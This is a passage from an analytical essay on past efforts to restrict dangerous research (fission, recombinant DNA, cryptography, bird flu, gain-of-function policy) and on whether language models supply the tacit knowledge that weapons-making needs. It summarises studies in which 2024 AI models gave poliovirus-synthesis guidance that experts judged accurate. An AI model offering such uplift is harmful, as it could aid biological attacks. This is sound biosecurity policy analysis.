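Keeping one result private may have misled the German nuclear project. At Szilard's urging and over Fermi's angry objections, Columbia withheld Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite, probably an impure sample, and concluded that it would not work. Physicists in Britain had made a similar error but corrected it using Fermi's figure, which Bothe did not have. Germany came to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which saboteurs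 and bombers later put out of action. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, because another German physicist suspected that impurities were to blame and the army thought purifying graphite would cost too much.

The halt in publication also hinted at secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist in military service, looked through recent American journals for responses to his work on fission. He found no papers on fission at all, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already passed on British reports. An abrupt halt in a busy field is easy to notice, and to hide it a censor would have to keep printing harmless papers on the same subject by the same people.

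### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared they would accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until a meeting could assess the hazards. *Another Asilomar?*, in The Scientist, describes the moratorium as voluntary and widely accepted. It restricted experiments but not what people could write, and the signatories publicly identified the work they feared in the letter.

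About 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975, according to Matthew Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025). They replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions, under which riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers or weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most academic biomedical research in the United States, turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Universities that broke the guidelines risked losing their grants, while private companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

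The feared microbes did not appear, and NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, but the guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It is accepting comments until 19 October (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

The organisers of the Asilomar conference knew that many participants worried about biological weapons, but they kept deliberate misuse off the agenda because they expected it to provoke alarm, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). They argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already dealt with the subject. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that some participants still wanted an explicit ban on weapons work, while others opposed any regulation.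 Treating the problem as a technical one of containment kept both groups taking part and left the scientists in charge.

The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor reason for confidence. It did not enter into force until a month after the Asilomar meeting, and it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union had signed it and sent three scientists to Asilomar, but was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

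The Asilomar organisers did not try to stop anyone from making weapons, though people often cite the meeting as if they had. Biologists who fear an accident have good reason to follow safety rules, because they and their students would be the first to fall ill. That reason does not apply to a government or group that wants a weapon, and nothing the organisers proposed would have stopped one.

### Cryptography

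Until the 1970s, governments did almost all work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the United States, that work belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones. In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published methods that let two people who had never met exchange messages nobody else could read. British government mathematicians had found the same methods several years earlier. Their employer kept the methods secret until 1997, but the secrecy delayed researchers outside government very little.

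In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was sponsoring a symposium at Cornell University that would include work on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports, which covered codes as well as missiles. Journalists found that Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that university lawyers would support them.

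In spring 1978, the US patent office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. His university had applied for a patent on the device the previous October. A 1951 law lets the office impose such orders even on inventions that the government neither funded nor owns, and anyone who discusses an invention under such an order can go to prison. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

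The NSA then asked Congress for power over cryptographic publications and failed to get it, according to The Encryption Compendium. It settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the agency before publication. By 1989 the agency was approving about 93 per cent of them, a spokeswoman said in a newspaper report that year, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. The report was about a submitted paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox that the NSA did not want published. John Gilmore, a programmer who had not agreed to the voluntary system, obtained a copy and distributed it over Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Merkle objected, but Gilmore could not face criminal charges and Xerox chose not to sue.

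Through the 1990s the government relied on export law. Encryption software counted as a munition, so posting it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it, could require a licence. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials also used the rules on technical data to restrict papers at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook containing printed encryption programs, but that exporting a disk with the same programs required a licence.

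In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms dealer. He sued in 1995. A federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code (the form of a program that people write and read) is speech that the US Constitution protects, and later that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that opinion so it could rehear the case, but in January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed the rules to let people post public source code if they notified officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the suit in 2003. As in the *Progressive* case, the government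 changed course before a higher court could settle the constitutional question.

The courts mattered, but the NSA was probably losing the fight over encryption anyway. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American firms resented having to sell a weaker version abroad. Researchers had argued since the 1970s that weak commercial codes were themselves a security threat, and by the 1990s most of industry agreed. The 1996 report also concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

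### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

By the early 1980s, officials also worried that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful science from American universities. A National Academies committee reported in 1982 that open academic research accounted for a very small part of the technology the Soviet Union had acquired. President Ronald Reagan largely accepted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985.

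The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and anything a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. If the government funds fundamental research at a university or laboratory and thinks national security requires control of the results, it must classify them. If it does not classify them, it may not restrict how people conduct or report the work unless a statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act or export-control law, says otherwise. George W. Bush's administration confirmed in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, that the directive still applied.

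The directive leaves officials two choices, to keep research open or to classify it. An agency cannot declare an unclassified university paper "sensitive" and order its author not to publish it. Classifying a result does little good if a dozen students and two journal referees have already read it, and classifying the project from the start would exclude most of the people who do the work, many of them foreign citizens. Universities like the directive because it allows no middle category. For the same reason, the government can do little about a dangerous unclassified result except ask the researchers not to publish it.

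### Mousepox and bird flu

Biologists' first serious scare over publication came from a study of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. Researchers in Canberra, Australia, were trying to control mice by making them infertile when they accidentally made the virus far more deadly, even to vaccinated animals. After consulting colleagues and officials, they published their findings in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Critics said someone might use the paper to do the same to smallpox. The researchers replied that a warning was useful, and that an expert could have worked out the method from earlier papers.

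Whether to limit publication became a more urgent question after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. In 2003 the editors of leading journals announced that they might occasionally change or reject a paper on security grounds. A National Academies committee that had examined the mousepox paper recommended a standing panel of advisers, and the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board could advise authors, journals and agencies but had no power to enforce its advice.

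A difficult decision about limiting publication arose in 2011, when two NIH-funded groups submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another.

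On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials with good reason to need them. (Some current proposals to limit biological training data for AI models follow a similar logic.) In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted about a year.

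The plan had problems from the start. Nobody had a system for deciding who could see the missing details, and it was unclear how such a system would fit with export and freedom-of-information law. Fouchier had already described his main finding at a conference in Malta in September. In February, a group made up largely of flu specialists met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because countries that supply virus samples expect to see the results.

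The board met again on 29 and 30 March, read revised manuscripts and heard a confidential briefing. This time it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Earlier reports had led many people to believe that Fouchier's virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the revised text made clear that it had not. Supporters of publication also said that the details would help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. The dissenters doubted that surveillance was quick or thorough enough for that, and one of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that the presentation to the board was one-sided. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

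The only legal obstacle was an export licence, which the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain before sending the revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence within days. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

### US policy on gain-of-function research

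Since 2012 the US government has concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund. A funder can refuse a proposal before anyone has learned anything from the work, whereas several people already know the result by the time a manuscript reaches a journal. The disputed work, called gain-of-function research, gives a pathogen a new or stronger property. In policies issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, the government told funders and universities to review this research. It also suspended funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses between 2014 and 2017.

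The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and calling for a replacement policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Two days later, in a notice called *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and rescinded its instructions for the 2024 policy. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

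The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Earlier rules applied to lists of particular pathogens, but this policy covers any biological agent. A single independent body reviews work that might meet the definition and should normally give its advice within 90 days. If researchers find that a project falls under the ban, they must stop it and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

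Its provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work, and a funder can require applicants to agree in advance to limits on sharing information. But the definition of harmful consequences includes an "information hazard", so officials can refuse to fund an experiment because of what its results would teach people. This avoids the difficulty NSDD-189 creates, because if the government never funds the work, it has no paper to censor. The ban exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern, but it covers proposals to make in a laboratory what someone has designed on a computer.

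Privately funded work remains mostly outside the government's control. Universities that take federal money must identify and report such work, but officials acknowledge that only Congress can prohibit it. Two careful reviewers could also disagree about whether the ban forbids a given vaccine study, because a footnote calls for weighing medical benefits against possible harm. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects still suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

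One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the date the rules take effect. NIH said on 28 July, in the notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until it set its own requirements. No agency appears to have published its requirements by early October.

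### Comparing the four attempts

| | Who had to comply | Agreement on the danger | Control of materials | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories in 1939, most American physicists from 1940 | Poor in 1939, strong in wartime | Possible, through uranium and large plants | Low: lost credit and slower reactor research |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field that relied on public grants | Broad on accidents, with weapons left out | Limited, mostly through safer laboratory strains | Some months' delay, then safety rules |
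| Cryptography | Some dozens of academics in 1977, anyone with a computer by the 1990s | None between the NSA and researchers | Impossible | High, because commerce needs encryption |
| Bird flu papers | Two research groups and two journals | Divided, even within the board | Partial, through virus samples and secure laboratories | Moderate: delayed surveillance and vaccine research |

Laboratories do not decide independently whether to publish. If they did, large groups would keep silent far less often than small ones. Suppose each laboratory had a 95 per cent chance of keeping silent. All of them would do so about 60 per cent of the time in a group of ten, and less than 1 per cent of the time in a group of a hundred. But Szilard's pact failed when the essential experiment was going on in only two places, since Fermi saw no point in holding back once Paris had published. In 1940 nobody wanted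 to be the physicist who helped Hitler, and that year's committee succeeded with far more people.

Whether scientists agreed seems to have mattered more than how many were involved. Their agreement depended partly on what they were asked to give up. Berg's letter asked biologists for a pause that would probably be short, and the 1940 committee let authors keep their claim to priority. The NSA, however, asked cryptographers to submit the main work of their careers to it, even though its interests were opposed to theirs. In the bird flu dispute, both sides could claim to be preventing a pandemic, and goodwill would not have helped them determine which side was right.

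When secrecy fails, governments can sometimes still control materials. After the French paper, a government could still guard uranium and watch for very large factories, but after Gilmore posted Merkle's paper, there was nothing left to guard. Flu is an intermediate case because a government can guard virus samples, but by 2012 laboratories could already order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers.

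These four cases became famous, which skews the sample. Researchers who quietly decide not to publish leave no controversy for historians to study, so voluntary restraint may succeed more often than the record suggests. In the recorded cases where restraint worked, it delayed publication. The American physicists' silence lasted about five years, past the end of the war with Germany. The dispute over Fouchier's paper held up the full text for about six months after the board's first advice, and the board had no plan for new vaccines or better surveillance in that time.

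## Why written instructions are not enough

The scientists and officials who tried to hold back papers on fission, cryptography and bird flu assumed that a capable reader could act on them. Sociologists of science have examined that assumption by studying attempts to repeat another group's work from documents. First attempts often fail, and success tends to follow contact with someone who has done the work before. People who doubt that AI spreads weapons skills rely heavily on this research.

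### Collins and the laser builders

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, and the British sociologist Harry Collins gave its best-known example. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed seven British laboratories that in 1971 had built or were building a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in early 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

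Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another that had one, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Even then their first attempts often failed, and they went back with more questions. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Another bought a laser from a Canadian company after its own attempt failed.

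Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In other cases the experts did not know what mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that builders then thought unimportant. A Canadian scientist spotted this only because of his long experience.

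Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be false. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

A single sentence saying that the electrodes need not be precise would have saved the struggling laboratory what Collins estimated at six months and £2,000. The knowledge was tacit only because nobody had told them, so the banister rail doesn't support the common reading of this study as proof that some skills cannot be put into words. In a later paper about a measurement that other laboratories were slow to repeat, Collins (2001) sorted tacit knowledge into kinds. Scientists hide some of it, leave some out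 because they don't realise the listener needs it, can pass some on only by showing, and have some without knowing it. Text can convey the first two kinds if somebody is willing to write them down and knows what to include.

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that no laboratory succeeded in building the laser when its informant was a middleman who had not built one himself. A language model likewise passes on knowledge of things it has not built, though it draws on far more sources than any visitor to a British laboratory could.

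### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. If designing a weapon depends on skills that people pass on in person, those skills can die out. A world that stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations would have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings. The version of the argument in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on histories of foreign bomb programmes and on interviews, limited to unclassified matters, with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories.

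The designers said they could not determine from physics and computer programs whether a new weapon would work. Some of their programs ran to a million lines and still left out important physics. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the explosive force measured in a test came within 25 per cent of it. Experienced people had to judge when to trust the program and when to ignore it. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

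A new weapons designer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another thought about seventy. Factories also asked designers to decide whether a small scratch or nick on a part mattered, and designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

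These people had a reason to stress their own judgement, because many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that judgement mattered, and that computer specialists did not claim their programs could replace it. A three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 provides better evidence. Staff recalled that confidence in the programs rose during the pause, especially after senior colleagues had left. A later test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many stockpiled weapons.

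The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists trying to use simulations to train successors to look after devices they cannot test. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the loss of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Most of the designers had worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error. For larger and simpler ones, as one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi, "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving". The early bomb programmes are therefore a better guide to what a newcomer would face. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six physicists, half of them young, could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Less than three years later Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, and most of their hardest problems were in engineering.

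Later programmes began with more information and took longer. The Soviet team had Fuchs's detailed description of the American bomb and needed four years to copy it. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, who helped write a working manual from memory, and needed five years. China reportedly gave Pakistan a tested design, and Pakistani engineers still spent several years mastering it. One US official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook design does not mean that "you can make a cake on the first try".

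These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Soviet Union and Britain were also building an industry to produce fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can say how long the weapon alone would have taken. Every foreign programme's first test seems to have succeeded, even in countries that had little or no personal contact with earlier designers. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had. A lack of tacit knowledge appears to slow a determined state but not stop it.

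It is hard to say whether a lack of hands-on experience would stop a small group that already had fissile material. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which concluded that the group would need experienced people from several fields. No one is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that such a group could make a crude bomb.

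### Soviet plants and a Japanese cult

Biological weapons programmes also found written instructions insufficient. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes two Soviet weapons, one using anthrax and the other smallpox, that Russian scientists designed for other sites to produce. The production sites received samples and long, step-by-step laboratory instructions, but their staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to help.

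Staff at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from Russia came to work alongside them. They also needed three years of experiments to adapt the protocol to their plant, their skills and local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Since the designers and producers worked for the same state, the rivalry that Collins found among laser builders is less likely to explain the difficulty, though Soviet secrecy may have played some part.

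Stepnogorsk was a factory built to supply an army. A small group would need far less material and might accept a much cruder result, so five years is a poor estimate of how long it would take. However, the group would not be able to call in designers for help.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, found a similar dependence on skill in an open laboratory. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines the work of scientists at Stony Brook, in New York State, who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel found that one step relied on a craft skill that even experienced workers struggled to reproduce reliably, though many commentators had taken the scientists' paper as a sign that anyone could now do the same.

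Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had money and experts but lacked the right experience. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, Olvera estimates the cult's wealth at about $1 billion and notes that its staff included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In 1993, members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, and harmed nobody. Their strain was harmless, and mistakes in preparing and spraying it would probably have made the attack fail anyway. Olvera attributes the failure to the experts' lack of practice in these steps, which they had never carried out before.

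In a comment on the essay, a reader with experience of handling DNA called the cult a case of "freakish incompetence" and argued that most of the laboratory work in question takes only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry. The reader's preferred example was the Rajneeshees, a religious commune that gave more than 700 people in Oregon food poisoning in 1984. That attack used a common germ and killed nobody, so it is weak evidence about mass killing. The objection still has some force, because Aum's use of a harmless strain reflected a missing fact rather than a missing skill, and a competent microbiologist could have supplied that fact in one sentence.

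The cult's chemists did better than its biologists. They made sarin, a nerve agent that members released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The same leaders ran both efforts, so bad management cannot fully explain why the anthrax failed.

### Organisation, integration and materials

According to Ouagrham-Gormley, a team that works together for years develops know-how that no single member fully possesses, and most of it disappears when the team splits up. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes a stronger version of the idea, in which an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole and individuals draw on it.

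Such know-how is especially hard to build up in secret programmes. Most start with little relevant expertise, and organising to avoid detection makes it harder for staff to learn from one another. Keeping teams separate for secrecy slowed even the Manhattan Project, which had many of the world's best physicists.

Someone then has to join together the stages of making a biological weapon. Each stage takes different skills and exposes living material to new conditions that may ruin it. The American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems they could not solve. Ouagrham-Gormley lists seven tasks in a complete project and criticises most assessments of AI for looking only at the early work of designing an agent.

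Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has an even chance of succeeding at each of the seven. Its chance of completing all of them is

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, or about one in 128.

A tool that made success certain on one task without affecting the others would double that chance, to one in 64. A tool that raised the odds on every task from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring the overall chance to about 21 per cent, nearly 27 times the original figure. This calculation ignores second attempts, which would help the group in every case. Ouagrham-Gormley is right that assessments should cover the whole chain, but doing so could make a language model look more dangerous, because it can give some sort of advice on every stage, while a new laboratory technique usually helps with one or two.

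Weapons makers also need equipment and raw materials. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists what a nuclear programme requires: fissile material, scientists of several kinds, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project. Iraq had many of these. From the mid-1970s it searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised furnaces and instruments from Western companies. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, none of them final. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the judgement that its "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled personnel. Iraq was also short of fissile material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, so better designers alone would not have given it a bomb.

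Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should exploit these difficulties. Export controls force a secret programme to buy from whoever will sell, and the equipment it collects may not work well together. Even the threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy part of its stock, which is a serious setback when the stock consists of living organisms.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

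In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people have underestimated the danger because they assume that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge useful to a technical project that people cannot easily put into words. Under this definition, it stops being tacit once someone does. They propose breaking what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking whether a model could explain each one.

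Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in July 2011 and then shot dead 69 more. Breivik had no real scientific training. He learned from material on the internet, obtained what he needed, made the explosive himself and assembled a working bomb. He kept detailed notes, partly as a record and partly to instruct imitators. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory procedures for working with animal viruses.

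Brent and McKelvey derive what they call "elements of success" from Breivik's notes and from past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. These are the things a person has to get right in a technical project with a definite goal, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They think language models can describe these elements in words, and they want safety tests to check each one instead of asking general questions about biology.

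They then talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which Vogel had studied. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), adds that it may already be too late for better tests to make much difference.

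The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult technical work without a teacher, but much weaker evidence that instructions are enough. According to the commentary, Breivik stressed in his notes that he had to choose between methods, adapt to circumstances and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems, which means he learned through practice. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried the same thing and gave up.

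The comparison between chemistry and virology is doubtful as well. A procedure with fewer or simpler steps can be harder to learn if the learner cannot see what went wrong. Olvera points out that a single stray bacterium can overwhelm a culture within hours, and that someone in an improvised laboratory might not understand the failure for weeks, if ever. Aum killed people with sarin but not with anthrax, which suggests that skill in one field is a poor guide to success in the other.

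Two people who knew the subject judged the advice in the poliovirus conversations to be accurate. The conversations do not show whether a novice could have followed it, and Vogel's findings give some reason to doubt that. However, the three models are now about two years old, so any errors they made are weak evidence about current models.

### The argument over "de-skilling"

Ouagrham-Gormley responds to arguments like Brent and McKelvey's, though she does not name them. She writes that since the 1980s people have claimed that one technology after another would remove the need for expertise in making biological weapons, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative and thinks the history of weapons programmes contradicts it. The earlier failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the people who made them,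 but a weaker reason to expect the prediction about AI to fail, especially since AI can answer questions, unlike the earlier technologies.

She also argues that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that a novice would not notice. This is a more serious problem when a mistake stays hidden until the end than when it shows up at once, because a learner who can't judge the advice may still be able to judge the result. She adds that even correct instructions need adjusting to the local water, equipment and reagents. The experience at Stepnogorsk supports this, though its staff had to wait for a visit from Russia before anyone could explain their failures. An adviser who was always available might have shortened those five years, but nobody can say by how much.

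Part of the disagreement is over a definition. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, "and perhaps cannot". The historical cases mostly show only that nobody had done so. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that someone could write much of it down. Ouagrham-Gormley is surely right that a tip about technique differs from trained manual skill, or from the experience of a team that has worked together for ten years. Researchers still disagree about how much of the difficulty each kind of knowledge accounts for.

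| What the person lacks | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that nobody mentioned | Rough electrodes work as well as precise ones | Anyone who knows it, including a model |
| Practised handling | Keeping a culture free of contamination | Repeated attempts with results that the learner can read |
| A team's shared know-how | Turning a Russian protocol into production at Stepnogorsk | Years of joint work, or people from a team that has succeeded |
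| Equipment or a finished component | The laser that a British laboratory bought | A willing supplier |

Good advice can supply missing facts almost immediately, and Aum might have benefited a great deal from it. But with hands-on skills, advice helps only as far as the learner can notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, and some failures give no sign. Aum's members sprayed a harmless strain that they believed was deadly. No adviser could have explained a problem that they had not noticed and did not ask about, though a good one might have told them to check.

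People who lack a skill can sometimes pay to have the work done instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, argues that automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials less of an obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around the obstacles that remain. Olvera replies that today's automated laboratories depend on experts who calibrate them for one job at a time, and that no legitimate laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps. Even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expect general-purpose laboratory robots eventually. Once those exist, the barrier would depend less on skill than on whether suppliers refuse dangerous customers.

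An experiment could do much to settle the argument. Researchers would give novices a harmless biological project with several stages and divide them into four groups. The first would have only documents, the second could also exchange written messages with a human expert, the third would work beside the expert, and the fourth would have a language model. If the novices who wrote to the expert did no better than those with only documents, most of the skill in that project could not be conveyed in text, and a chatbot could help little. If they did as well as those who worked beside the expert, Brent and McKelvey would be largely right. Existing studies cover parts of this, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, and a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work.

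Experiments with volunteers cannot show why real groups have failed, and outsiders have few cases to study. Governments probably know of more cases. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is kept confidential to prevent misuse.

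## What a language model adds to books and search engines

Scientists in the British laboratories that Collins studied could read everything published about the laser, but they still had to ask someone who had built one. A book cannot answer questions about the reader's own apparatus. A search engine finds more pages, but the reader still has to understand them and work out which ones apply. A language model responds to the reader's specific question and to follow-up questions.

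A language model changes access to weapons knowledge in six ways. It can gather scattered sources, restate specialist text at the reader's level, diagnose a failure, raise points the reader did not know to ask about, and combine separate disciplines into one plan. When it runs as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps towards a goal, it can also do some of the work. Each of these lowers a different barrier, so people who disagree about whether AI "gives access" to weapons knowledge may be discussing different things.

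In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, compared viruses to the world's finest clocks. He doubted that a do-it-yourselfer could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. Suppose a beginner inherits a mechanical wristwatch that gains ten minutes a day. She has a few tools, no training and a language model.

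### Finding sources and explaining them

Someone looking for a watch part can use the number on the movement, the mechanism inside the watch, to find a service sheet, a parts list, a dealer's catalogue and old forum threads, one of which mentions that a more common movement uses the same spring. Collecting all this might take a weekend with a search engine, or a few minutes with a model that can search the web. Biologists can save time in the same way. The Belfer Center report cites work in which the model GPT-4o helped find the published studies behind sets of virus sequences in a public database and extract data from them.

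For someone who already knows what to look for, this barrier was fairly low. Language models typically err by inventing things. A model may supply a part number that does not exist or mix up the sheets for two similar watch movements. Search tools help with this. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses. They found that letting one of its components search effectively stopped it from inventing ideas that seemed new but were implausible. But the pages that a search finds may also be wrong. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, but the training data also contained evidence of which sources were right. Such evidence may be missing for an obscure watch if the only sources are two forum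 posts that disagree.

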